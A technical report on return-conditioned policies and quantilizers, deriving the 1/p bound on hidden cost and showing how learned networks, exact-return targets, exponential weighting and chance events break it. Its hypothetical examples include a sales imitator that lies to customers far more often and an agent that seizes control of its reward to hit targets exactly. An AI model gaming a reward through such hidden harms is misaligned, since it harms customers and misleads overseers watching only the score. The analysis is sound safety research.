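# The 1/p cost bound for return-conditioned policies, and how learning error breaks it

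## What return-conditioned policies and quantilizers are

A return-conditioned policy is a program that chooses actions by imitating recorded behaviour that earned a requested score. Developers train a neural network on logs of scored episodes, and the network learns which actions tended to go with which scores. To get good behaviour, they give it a high score, and it acts roughly as the people or machines in the log acted when they earned that much. A quantilizer, a slightly older idea from AI safety research, is an agent that picks at random among the better actions a trusted source might have taken, instead of looking for the best action.

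Quantilizers and policies that condition exactly on a return both limit how much expected harm can increase. If the requested outcome had probability p under the original behaviour, exact conditioning can make no action more than 1/p times as likely as before, and can multiply the expected value of any harm by at most 1/p. For an outcome with probability 1/10, expected hidden damage can therefore grow at most tenfold. A quantilizer obeys the same kind of limit by construction. But real return-conditioned policies are neural networks that learn the conditional probabilities only approximately, and it is much less clear that the limit still holds for them.

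### A robot whose log records only speed

The terms below come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical feedback. Suppose a hospital robot carries ten parcels of glassware per shift, and porters have steered it by remote control for some months. The *state* is everything its controller can use to make a decision: position, load, parcels left, and points so far. The *action* is a route and a pace. The *reward* is one point when a parcel arrives within five minutes and nothing otherwise. One shift is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, from 0 to 10. The *return-to-go* is the part of the return still to come.

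The *base policy*, β, gives the probability that the porters take each action in each state. The log does not record breakages.

### Training on scores, then asking for one

For each decision in the log, the network receives the state and the return that followed, and it outputs a probability for every available action. Training raises the probability of the action the porter actually took. In symbols, it minimises

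−Σ log π(a | s, g)

over all recorded decisions, where π is the network's policy, a the recorded action, s the state and g the return. This is the ordinary loss of supervised learning. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, define the whole family of methods by it. (They feed in the return of the full episode where other versions use the return-to-go. If the state includes the points already scored, the two carry the same information.)

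With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss reaches its minimum at the policy that Bayes' rule gives:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This is the *exact conditional policy*, which reweights each action of the base policy by how often the wanted return followed it. The denominator, p, is the *event probability*, the chance of getting the wanted return under the base policy. The numerator is also a probability, so it is at most 1, and the fraction is at most 1/p.

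For the last parcel of the shift, the return-to-go is either 1 or 0, which makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the log holds 1,000 such deliveries, all from the same state, and the porters used three routes.

| Route | Trips | On time | Base policy | Exact conditional policy, given "on time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow corridor | 900 | 54 | 90% | 54% |
| Short cut | 90 | 36 | 9% | 36% |
| Sprint | 10 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

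A hundred of the thousand trips arrived on time, so p is 0.1. The right-hand column is each route's share of those hundred. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) give the same counting estimate and explain that it rarely suffices, because a real log may contain no episode that matches both the state and the requested return. A network can fill the gap by generalising. In their example, after hitting a ball a few times at various speeds, an agent should learn that a faster ball takes a harder hit. The *learned policy* is the network's version of the exact conditional policy, and all the uncertainty about the 1/p limit comes from using it in place of the exact one.

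The operator first picks a *target return*, say 8 for the shift, and the policy then runs in a loop. At each step, the network takes the target and the state and outputs action probabilities, the robot draws an action from them, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The operator's software subtracts the reward from the target, and the loop repeats. If the first parcel is on time, the target drops to 7 with nine parcels left. If the first three are late, the target is still 8 with seven parcels left, a combination that nothing in the log can match.

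The wording of the request and the way the robot chooses its action both matter for safety. "Exactly 8" is a rarer event than "at least 8", so its p is smaller and its limit looser. The basic method conditions on the exact figure, but Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, also describes a version with an extra input meaning "more than this much", trained on past episodes that beat the stated amount. Because the limit concerns probabilities, it holds only if the robot samples actions in the stated proportions. Some implementations don't do this. When evaluating policies with continuous actions, such as joint torques, Srivastava's group followed convention and used the single most probable action.

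### Where the method came from

Conventional reinforcement learning predicts the score from the action and then looks for actions with high predicted scores. In 2019, Schmidhuber proposed reversing this, with the score as an input and the action as the output, and called the result upside-down reinforcement learning. Its commands take the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience can therefore be used as a correct example of following the command for the reward it earned in the time it took. A 1,000-step run yields about half a million such examples. The proposal went against the prevailing view. Srivastava and colleagues note that Barto and Dietterich had concluded in 2004 that a reinforcement learning problem could not, in general, be turned entirely into a supervised one.

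In that first practical version, the agent starts with random actions, then repeatedly retrains on its best episodes and raises its target return slightly. Its base policy therefore improves during training. This report concerns the offline version, which learns from a fixed log. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made this version popular. It treats an episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and trains a GPT-style network to predict the next action. In the paper's opening illustration, the network is trained only on random walks on a graph, but produces shortest paths when conditioned on the highest return. On standard simulated locomotion tasks, scaled so that 100 is expert performance, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a leading conventional method and 46.4 for plain imitation.

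The transformer mattered less than the conditioning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes later work by Emmons and colleagues in which a small, plain network given the same return input matched the Decision Transformer on most of those locomotion tasks. The method is still in use. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), a Decision Transformer controls traffic signals on a simulated grid of junctions to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Raising the target return from −400 to 100 cut the emergency vehicle's travel time from 138.2 to 72.4 seconds. It also raised the delay for each civilian vehicle from 5.4 to 16.8 seconds, which the researchers could see because they measured it.

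### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed quantilizers in 2015 for cases where an agent's utility function, the numerical goal it is given, leaves out something its designers care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximises such a function will accept any amount of damage the function omits in exchange for a slightly higher score.

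Taylor's remedy relies on a source of ordinary behaviour, for instance the actions a human would be likely to take. People rarely crash markets in the course of trading, even though no one wrote "do not crash the market" into their instructions. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions of the base policy by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q (measured by probability, so that common actions take up more room), and samples from what remains in the original proportions. At q = 1 it simply imitates. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser confined to actions the base policy might conceivably take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that matters:

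Q(a) ≤ β(a) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a. Every action that makes the cut has its probability divided by q, and an action lying across the threshold gets only the share left over. Ties at the threshold need a rule. Carey allows any ordering, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has a closed formula that splits the leftover share among tied actions in proportion to their base probability.

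For the robot's last parcel, expected utility is the chance of arriving on time: 6% by the slow corridor, 40% by the short cut, and 100% at a sprint. The sprint and the short cut together make up exactly the top tenth of the base policy, so a 0.1-quantilizer sprints 10% of the time and otherwise takes the short cut. The exact conditional policy also sprints 10% of the time, but it still takes the slow corridor more than half the time, because over half of the on-time deliveries in the log were lucky slow ones. The two policies have the same upper bound on risk, but the exact conditional policy would be on time in about 28% of cases, against 46% for the quantilizer. Conditioning on a good result favours luck as well as good choices, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists among the known limits of the method.

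A quantilizer picks at random instead of taking the top-ranked action because the measure used for ranking may be flawed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick from a large heap is very likely fine, whereas hard optimisation for a flawed measure may select the rotten one. The same passage raises the problem of where to get a trusted heap.

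### Cost, likelihood ratio and KL divergence

Three quantities make all this precise. *Cost* is a measure of harm that the return does not record and the designer may not know how to write down. It can be any function C(s, a) that is never negative. Its average under the base policy is the *base cost*:

base cost = Σ β(a | s) × C(s, a)

with the sum running over actions. The safety argument needs this number to be small, and nothing in the mathematics makes it so. It is an assumption about the demonstrators. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* it appears as an unknown cost whose expectation under the reference behaviour is at most 1. Carey puts the reasoning in terms of teaching: a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate them properly. If every sprint smashes one parcel and the other routes are harmless, the porters' base cost is 0.01 broken parcels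 per delivery. The exact conditional policy and the 0.1-quantilizer both raise it to 0.1. A maximiser, which always sprints, raises it to 1.

The *likelihood ratio* compares two policies on one action:

ratio = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Under the exact conditional policy, the ratio of its probability to the base policy's is 0.6 for the slow corridor, 4 for the short cut and 10 for the sprint. The 1/p limit applies to the largest of these ratios. It does not hold for a policy that always outputs one exact value from a continuous range, because the base policy gives any exact value a probability of zero. Carey notes that the possible harm is then unbounded. The Decision Transformer's usual form for continuous control is such a policy, since it learns by squared error and returns a single value.

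The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of such a ratio. For two distributions P and Q over actions,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

Training a return-conditioned policy amounts to reducing the KL divergence from the exact conditional policy to the learned one, averaged over the states and returns in the log. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

### Does a trained network inherit the limit?

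Sam Marks and Adam Jermyn connected the two lines of work in 2022. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks considered what a Decision Transformer's operator might condition on, and wrote that aiming for a high percentile of past rewards, such as the 95th, "is an implementation of a quantilizer". That is exact if the quantilizer ranks whole recorded episodes, luck included, and the operator asks for the top 5% of them. If it ranks actions by expected utility instead, only the ceiling still applies, as the robot example shows. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn started with the quantilizer and proposed building it by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, though he doubted that it would gain much over the model itself. Both arguments depend heavily on how safe the underlying data are.

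They also describe a model that conditions correctly. Carey had already pointed out that a quantilizer trained by imitation is trained only on samples from the base policy and only approximates the ideal quantilizer, to which the guarantee applies. He trained his to imitate the top-scoring fraction of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues used essentially the same procedure as a baseline for the Decision Transformer. With plentiful data, the two methods scored about the same, at 56.7 for imitating the top tenth and 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the usual data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and the filtered imitator 28.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the low-scoring episodes, which the Decision Transformer learns from and the filter discards. Learning from these episodes improves performance, but it also means that the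 network's behavior when conditioned on a high score depends partly on episodes that never earned one, and no counting argument covers that dependence.

A learned policy can be close to the exact conditional policy on average and still break the limit. Suppose the robot's learned policy sprints 20% of the time where the exact conditional policy sprints 10%, and takes the slow corridor that much less often. The KL divergence between them is about 0.04 (in natural logarithms), which most engineers would call a good fit. But sprints and breakages are now both twenty times as likely as they were under the porters, double what the limit allows.

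## Deriving the bound for one decision

The limit that the robot's learned policy broke takes two short steps to derive. The derivation needs a base policy β, a state s, and an event E that may follow the decision, such as an on-time delivery or a return of at least 8. Summed over the actions, the event probability is

p = P(E | s) = Σ β(a | s) × P(E | s, a)

### From Bayes' rule to a limit on harm

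Written for an event E, the exact conditional policy is

π(a | s, E) = β(a | s) × P(E | s, a) / p

Since P(E | s, a) can't exceed 1, for every action

π(a | s, E) ≤ β(a | s) / p

Now take any cost C(s, a) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it, and add up over the actions:

Σ π(a | s, E) × C(s, a) ≤ (1/p) × Σ β(a | s) × C(s, a)

The left side is the expected cost of the conditional policy, and the right side is the base cost times 1/p. The cost C must be nonnegative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. This is the only condition on C, so the inequality holds simultaneously for costs as different as broken glassware, frightened patients and scuffed walls. It covers a single decision, and the factors can multiply over a sequence of decisions.

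When harm depends on chance, as it often does, C(s, a) is the average harm that follows action a, over unlucky outcomes as well as lucky ones. A policy that copies the actions of successful episodes does not also get their luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* calls this distinction a potential source of errors.

How close does a policy come to the limit? The likelihood ratio of an action is exactly P(E | s, a) / p, so an action reaches 1/p only if it guarantees the event. The robot's sprint did, which is why its ratio was the full 10. For the cost bound to hold with equality, all the cost must sit on actions that guarantee E. In general, the change in expected cost is

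cost under π − base cost = Cov(P(E | s, a), C(s, a)) / p

where Cov is the covariance, under the base policy, between an action's chance of success and its cost. If harmful actions succeed no more often than harmless ones, conditioning adds no expected harm, however small p is. The danger comes from harmful actions that work.

The bound can also be very loose. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives an example with two levers that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The base policy pulls each lever half the time, so p is 0.5 and the bound is 1/p = 2. The policy conditioned on a payout pulls the levers with probability 0.495 and 0.505, so neither lever's probability grows by more than a factor of 1.01. The chance of a payout rises only from 0.5 to 0.50005.

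### A harmful action that works

Suppose a program imitates telephone salespeople, who handle a call in one of three ways. Most only read out the terms (careful), some fit the offer to the customer (skilled), and a few lie about the price (harmful). The log records sales but not lies, and the operator conditions the program on a sale.

| Action | Base policy | Chance of a sale | Likelihood ratio after conditioning | Exact conditional policy | 0.05-quantilizer |
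|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Skilled | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The event probability is 0.014 + 0.029 + 0.007 = 0.05, so no action can become more than 20 times as likely. Lying becomes 14 times as likely rather than 20, because a lie leads to a sale only 70% of the time. If each lie does one unit of damage, the base cost is 0.01 per call and the conditional policy's expected cost is 0.14, below the bound of 0.20.

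Sales rise from 5% of calls to about 16%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* shows that, for one decision, the relative rise in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the likelihood ratio under the base policy. Here the divergence is 2.23, and lying contributes 1.69 of that. About three fifths of the new policy's sales came from lies, which an operator who looked only at the sales figures would not see.

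### Why a quantilizer does best under the limit

A cap on every likelihood ratio implies a cap on every cost. Taylor also proved the converse. If a policy π has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost, then no action can be more than 1/q times as likely under π as under the base policy β. To prove this, suppose some action a\* exceeds that ratio, and choose the cost that is 1 for a\* and 0 for everything else. The base cost is then β(a\*), and the expected cost of π is π(a\*), which is more than β(a\*)/q by assumption. This contradicts the bound on expected cost. It also follows that π can never take an action that β never takes, because the base cost for that action would be zero and any positive probability would exceed the cap.

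So a designer who wants protection against every possible hidden cost has no choice but to cap every ratio. (A designer who knows more can do better. If lying is the only worry and the software can detect it, a ban on lying beats any cap.)

Quantilization gets the most expected utility of any policy under the cap, according to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper. The cap limits the probability of each action a to β(a)/q. If a policy gives a better action less than its limit while giving some probability to a worse one, shifting a little probability from the worse to the better raises expected utility and stays within the cap. An optimal policy therefore gives the best actions their full limits, at most one action a probability between zero and its limit, and the rest zero. Apart from ties, this policy is the q-quantilizer.

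In the sales example, the 0.05-quantilizer ranks actions by their chance of a sale, which puts lying first. It raises the probability of lying to its cap of 0.20 and gives the remaining 0.80 to skilled calls. It sells on 22% of calls, against 16% for the conditional policy, but it also lies more often. A fairer comparison gives both policies the same largest likelihood ratio. With q set to 1/14, the quantilizer lies on 14% of calls, as often as the conditional policy, but sells on 18.4%. Carey states this as a general theorem: for any policy confined to actions in the demonstrations, a quantilizer capped at that policy's largest likelihood ratio does at least as well on the stated reward, with the same worst-case guarantee.

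The conditional policy falls short because it selects by outcome, as it did with the robot's lucky slow deliveries, so careful calls keep 28% of the probability. If each action fully determined its outcome, there would be no shortfall. Conditioning on "utility at or above this threshold" would then discard every action below the threshold and divide the probabilities of the rest by p, which is quantilization with q = p.

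When outcomes are uncertain, selecting by outcome can favour a plainly worse action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example, to which figures have been added here. One action always returns 0.9. The other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The base policy chooses each action half the time, and the operator asks for a return of exactly 1. Only the second action can produce that, so the conditional policy always chooses it, and the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Conditioning has still worked as intended, since the chance of a return of 1 has doubled from 5% to 10%. The second action is also only twice as likely as before, far below the limit of 20. The bound restricts how far hidden harm can grow, but it guarantees nothing about the average return.

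### Choosing the event

The operator's choice of what to condition on determines how much protection the bound gives. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks describes three ways to ask for a high reward: specify a fixed value, specify a percentile of past rewards, or weight each reward in proportion to its exponential.

With a fixed target, the operator names a return that would be good enough, say 100. Marks compares the resulting policy to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above some standard. MIRI describes a known weakness of satisficers, which is that building a maximiser can be an excellent way to reach the standard. A policy that conditions exactly on a fixed target is partly protected, because it can build a maximiser at most 1/p times as often as the demonstrators would have. But the operator doesn't choose p, which depends on the state as well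 as the target. The same target of 100 might have a probability of 0.3 from one state and 0.0001 from another, which would raise the limit from about 3 to 10,000 without any change in the request.

For very specific requests, p can be so small that the bound is meaningless. *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a 2021 forum note, applies this to language models such as GPT-3. Because they generate human-like text, they can be modeled as quantilizers, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If each word of a twenty-word prompt had a one in ten chance of coming next, the bound would allow harm to grow by a factor of 10^20.

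Setting the target return as a percentile fixes the limit in advance. Asking for a return in the top 10% gives a factor of at most 10, and the top 1% a factor of at most 100, the same figures Taylor derived for quantilizers. This works only if the operator takes the percentile among returns from the current state. A robot that has already been late three times may have almost no chance of reaching the top 5% of all recorded shifts.

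With exact conditioning, a percentile target also limits how often the policy repeats a rare trick. In the comments on his post, Marks considers a memory of 10,000 episodes in which the agent has cheated once, by accident, and scored far above every other episode. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and a policy that fits them well can't cheat every time, because 499 of them involved no cheating. Exact conditioning would give cheating a probability of 1 in 500, which is 20 times its frequency in the full memory. A commenter objected that one freak score would change the network's entire estimate of which rewards are possible, and that its behaviour would change at once. Marks replied that the operator reads the target off the recorded episodes, so the network doesn't have to estimate where the 95th percentile lies. The 1 in 500 figure holds for the exact conditional policy, but the commenter's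 doubt is about a trained network, whose behaviour can't be determined by counting episodes.

Raising the percentile loosens the limit on harm and can also lower the average return. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* simulates a choice among 100 options. One has a mean reward of 0.9 and varies little. The other 99 have a mean of 0.5 and usually give rewards close to 0 or 1. Conditioning on a moderately high reward favors the steady option, because it reliably exceeds the threshold. Past some point, the threshold is so high that mostly the volatile options exceed it, and the average reward falls below that of the base policy.

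#### Weights instead of events

Marks's third way has no event in it. Every return gets a weight, and higher returns get more. The bound still applies, provided the weight w always lies between 0 and 1. Writing E[ ] with square brackets for an expected value under the base policy, the weighted policy is

π(a | s) = β(a | s) × E[w | s, a] / E[w | s]

An average of numbers no larger than 1 is also no larger than 1, so each likelihood ratio is at most 1/E[w | s]. Conditioning on an event is the special case where w is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Conversely, weighting by any such w is equivalent to flipping a coin after each episode that lands heads with probability w, and conditioning on heads.

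The simplest weight is the return itself, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The limit is then one over the average scaled return, and it is often low. If the porters average 6 parcels out of 10, no action can become more than 1.67 times as likely.

However, the limit applies to each update separately. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, studied what happens when each updated policy becomes the base policy for the next update. They proved that, under mild conditions, the policy's value converges to that of the best policy using only actions the original base policy sometimes took. In the sales example, lying goes from 1% of calls to 14% after one round, 61% after two and 92% after three. Each round stays within its own limit, but the ratio to the original salespeople's rate of lying approaches 100, the maximum for an action they took 1% of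 the time.

Exponential weights are much more aggressive. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single network on recorded play from 41 Atari games, from beginner to expert level, and needed a way to get expert play out of it. At each step, the network predicts a distribution over returns. The software multiplies each return's probability by exp(κ × scaled return), with κ set to 10, draws a return from the result, and then draws an action to match. Averaged over the draws, this is the weighted policy above with

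w = exp(κ × (scaled return − 1))

Since w is at least exp(−κ), the limit is at most exp(κ), which is about 22,000 for κ = 10. An operator using a percentile would have to ask for the top 0.005% to get a limit that high.

In the log of 10,000 episodes, suppose the one episode with cheating has a scaled return of 1 and the others all have 0.2. Exponential weighting with κ = 10 gives cheating a probability of 23%, compared with 0.2% under the percentile rule. Marks was more nervous about exponential weighting for much the same reason, that an action with a very high reward becomes likely even if the demonstrators hardly ever took it. His formula uses the unscaled reward, so if rewards have no ceiling, no w stays below 1 and there is no limit.

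His appendix connects the exponential rule to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way of fine-tuning models. Choosing whole trajectories in proportion to their base probability times exp(reward) gives the policy that this method aims for, which maximises expected reward minus KL divergence from the base policy. The match is exact for whole trajectories, including their chance outcomes. For a single action with an uncertain result, the exponential weight also favours risk. With κ = 10, a coin flip between returns of 0 and 1 gets 74 times the weight of a certain 0.5.

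#### Exact returns on a continuous scale

If returns can take any value in a range, the probability of getting exactly 8 is zero, and 1/p is meaningless. Bayes' rule still works with probability densities, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues note in describing the conditional policy as the base policy reweighted by the density of the return:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × f(g | s, a) / f(g | s)

But a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so the step that produced the 1/p limit fails. The largest value of f(g | s, a) / f(g | s) over the actions replaces 1/p, and it can be large even for an ordinary request.

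Suppose the ordinary action, taken 99% of the time, gives a return anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal density. A rare action, taken 1% of the time, always gives a return between 7.95 and 8.05. Asking for exactly 8 makes the rare action 50 times as likely, so it is taken half the time. Asking for 8 or more makes it only 2.5 times as likely, and the bound for that request is about 5 times. Asking for an exact return raises the odds of actions with precise returns, and controlling one's own score is a good way to be precise. A commenter on Marks's post argued similarly that an agent that had seized control of its reward could hit the requested figure every time, while honest play would often land too high or too low.

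Rounding returns restores a finite limit, because each interval has a positive probability. Lee and colleagues' network sorts returns into bins one point wide. Conditioning on a bin from 7.5 to 8.5 makes the rare action about 9 times as likely, which equals the limit because the rare action's return always falls in that bin.

### What the limit assumes about cost

The argument so far assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. They can also be good, and Carey worked out what a policy can guarantee in that case. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer did not. Demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k. So k resembles the base cost, except that any hidden benefits are subtracted from the harms.

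Suppose first that no action can have an implicit reward above some ceiling c. Then c minus the implicit reward is a non-negative cost, and its average over the demonstrations is at most c + k. A q-quantilizer multiplies that by at most 1/q, and rearranging gives Carey's guarantee:

average implicit reward ≥ −k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

When c is 0, the bound reduces to k/q. The proof uses only the cap on likelihood ratios, so the exact conditional policy has the same guarantee with p in place of q. The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose every honest sales call earns one unit of goodwill and every lie loses 100. The salespeople average 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 per call, but the conditional policy averages −13.14, and the 0.05-quantilizer averages −19.2, the lowest average the guarantee permits.

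If hidden harm is at most c but hidden benefit has no upper limit, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. Carey concludes that the best available guarantee comes from either maximising the explicit reward, which guarantees its maximum value minus c, or imitating the demonstrators, which guarantees their average explicit reward minus k. A policy in between may lose the rare action whose large hidden benefit made the demonstrations adequate, without gaining the full explicit reward.

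If hidden payoffs have neither a floor nor a ceiling, exact imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. A large hidden loss on the first action and a hidden gain on the second can be sized so that the demonstrators break even while the policy loses. For example, if a lie loses 100 and a careful call gains 1.43, the salespeople average zero and the conditional policy loses 13.6 per call. If both figures are a million times larger, the salespeople still average zero, but the policy loses 13.6 million per call.

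Taylor worried that ordinary human behaviour might be like this. According to MIRI's summary, the paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Everyday acts could have enormous long-run consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out across the things people do. A policy that reweights those acts can multiply the harms and lose the benefits that offset them.

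A designer can always make the cost non-negative by counting only harms, and the 1/p bound then holds without further conditions. But the base cost becomes the gross harm, which in the goodwill example is 1 per call instead of 0.01, so the bound allows a cost of up to 20 per call. If ordinary actions have vast effects in both directions, the gross harm is vast even for demonstrators nobody would call dangerous, and a limit of twenty times that amount gives little protection. The bound is much more useful for confined jobs like parcel delivery, where the choice of corridor is unlikely to have a large hidden benefit and the worst hidden harms are of a kind that porters already avoid.

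## Applying the bound to a whole episode

A policy chooses actions but not how the environment responds to them, so the bound for one decision does not automatically cover a shift of ten deliveries. The logged episodes in which the event E happened, such as the shifts with at least 8 points, are easy to confuse with the new episodes that result from running the exact conditional policy in the real building.

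For the logged successes, the 1/p limit does hold over the whole episode. Call the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards its *trajectory*, τ. Conditioning on E discards every trajectory without E and divides the probability of the others by p:

P(τ | E) = P(τ) / p if E happens in τ, and 0 otherwise

Conditioning makes no trajectory more than 1/p times as likely as it was before, so the average cost grows by a factor of at most 1/p. The cost can be any non-negative function of the whole trajectory, so the bound also covers harm that comes only from a particular combination of actions.

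The porters' successful shifts also had working lifts and empty corridors. The conditional policy copies the porters' choices from those shifts, but the lifts still break down as often as before.

### The ratio as a product over steps

Let h be the history at some step, meaning everything that has happened so far, including the current state. The exact conditional policy multiplies the base probability of action a by P(E | h, a) / P(E | h). The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the probabilities of its responses cancel out of the likelihood ratio. That leaves one factor per step:

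likelihood ratio of τ = product over steps of P(E | h, a) / P(E | h)

To see how large this can get, imagine a running estimate of the chance of E, which always assumes that the porters will make the remaining decisions. It starts at p. Each action moves it, and each response of the environment moves it again. If E happens, the estimate ends at 1, so all the movements together have multiplied it by 1/p. The likelihood ratio contains only the movements due to actions. Dividing out the others gives, for any episode in which E happens,

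likelihood ratio of τ = (1/p) × product over steps of (estimate before the response / estimate after it)

In a deterministic environment, the action determines the environment's response, so the estimate is the same before and after that response and every fraction is 1. The original product then telescopes, because the numerator of each factor cancels the denominator of the next. The ratio is 1/p for episodes in which E happens and 0 for all others, so new episodes have the same distribution as the logged successes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives text generation as an example, because the model picks a word and the new state is the old text with that word added. The environment is no longer deterministic once a person or a search engine replies to the text in a way the model can't determine.

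When responses are partly random, an unlucky one lowers the estimate. That makes the response's fraction greater than 1, which pushes the likelihood ratio above 1/p.

### A lift that is out of order

Suppose the robot has one parcel left to deliver by lift. Half the time the lift works, and the parcel is certain to arrive on time. When the lift is out of order, the robot can be on time only by going straight through the intensive care unit. The porters took that route once in every 1,000 times they found the lift out of order.

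The chance of an on-time delivery at the start is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.5005, so the limit looks like 2.

| | Base policy | Logged successes | New episodes under the exact conditional policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift out of order | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Trip through intensive care | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Parcel on time | 50.05% | 100% | 100% |

Trips through intensive care are twice as common among the logged successes as under the base policy, as the limit allows, but they are 1,000 times as common when the conditioned policy runs new episodes. Once the robot is at a broken lift, only one action can lead to an on-time delivery, and conditioning gives that action probability 1. In the product formula, the breakdown lowers the estimated probability of on-time delivery from 0.5005 to 0.001, which multiplies the original factor of 2 by about 500.

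The bound for one decision still holds. At the broken lift, the event probability is 0.001, so the bound is 1,000, and the policy reaches it exactly. The mistake is applying the value of p from the start of the episode to a decision that comes after some bad luck.

The good luck also does not offset the bad. A working lift contributes a fraction of 0.5 and a broken one a fraction of 500, so the average is about 250. This average can never be below 1, because the estimate after the response equals, on average, the estimate before it, and the average reciprocal of a varying quantity is greater than the reciprocal of its average.

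When an episode includes several pieces of bad luck, the increases in risk multiply. If the route has two such lifts, p is about 0.25 and the limit appears to be 4. On a quarter of trips both lifts are out, and the conditional policy takes the dangerous route twice. The porters did that once in four million trips, so a harm that needs both detours, such as carrying an infection from one ward to another, becomes a million times as likely.

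This is consistent with the theorem in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, which guarantees that the success rate never falls at any state. Here the success rate rises from about 50% to 100%. Russo writes there that exact success conditioning cannot "induce dangerous distribution shift", but the theorem behind that statement does not cover costs that the success signal leaves out.

A measure of policy change from the same paper would also fail to show the problem. It adds up the chi-squared divergence between the two policies over the states that successful episodes visit. The divergence at the broken lift is 999, but only one successful episode in a thousand reaches it, so the total is about 1. The total for the sales program is more than twice as large, even though no action there became more than 14 times as likely.

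### When the environment is almost deterministic

Many tasks are nearly deterministic, and one might hope that a little randomness does only a little damage. For the return, this is true under some conditions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove it for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, on three assumptions:

- From every possible starting state, the base policy earns exactly the target return with probability at least α.
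- At every step, whatever the action, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
- The operator lowers the target by each reward received, as in the usual return-to-go scheme.

The exact conditional policy then satisfies

average target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The proof follows the telescoping product and adds an error term for each transition that might differ from the usual one. This can happen at any of the H steps in an episode, and each time it can lower the return by at most H, which gives the factor of H². An appendix extends the result to policies conditioned on a return at or above a threshold.

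For ten deliveries, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 12 points, more than the robot could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The shortfall can be large even when ε is tiny, if reaching the target depends on luck. In one of the paper's examples, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. An operator who asks for a return of 1 will get ε on average. Here α equals ε, so the term ε/α stays at 1 however close the environment comes to being deterministic.

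A rare departure can do only limited damage to the average return, because a policy can't miss its target by more than H points. Hidden cost has no such ceiling, and the 1/p limit compares it with a base cost that may be tiny. Suppose the lift fails once in 10,000 trips. Then p is about 0.9999, the limit is about 1.0001, and the robot never misses its target. Yet it goes through intensive care on one trip in 10,000, compared with one in ten million for the porters, so the ratio is still 1,000. A more reliable lift would reduce the number of dangerous trips but not the ratio.

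A designer who knows that the harm in one episode can't exceed c can limit how much unusual transitions add to the expected cost. Under any policy, the chance of at least one unusual transition in an episode is at most εH, so the episodes that contain one add at most εHc. For the more reliable lift, that is 0.0001 × c. This limits the absolute amount of harm, but it requires knowledge about hidden costs that the 1/p bound was meant to make unnecessary.

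Full determinism restores the bound, but the bound can still be very large. Brandfonbrener et al. also describe a deterministic environment with four states and two actions in each. A target return of 0 produces a policy substantially worse than the base policy. Any other target that would lead the policy to prefer the better first action has a probability of at most 10^(−H/2) under the base policy, where H is the episode length. For a 20-step episode, 1/p is then at least ten billion, so the bound provides almost no protection.

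### Conditioning only on what the policy controls

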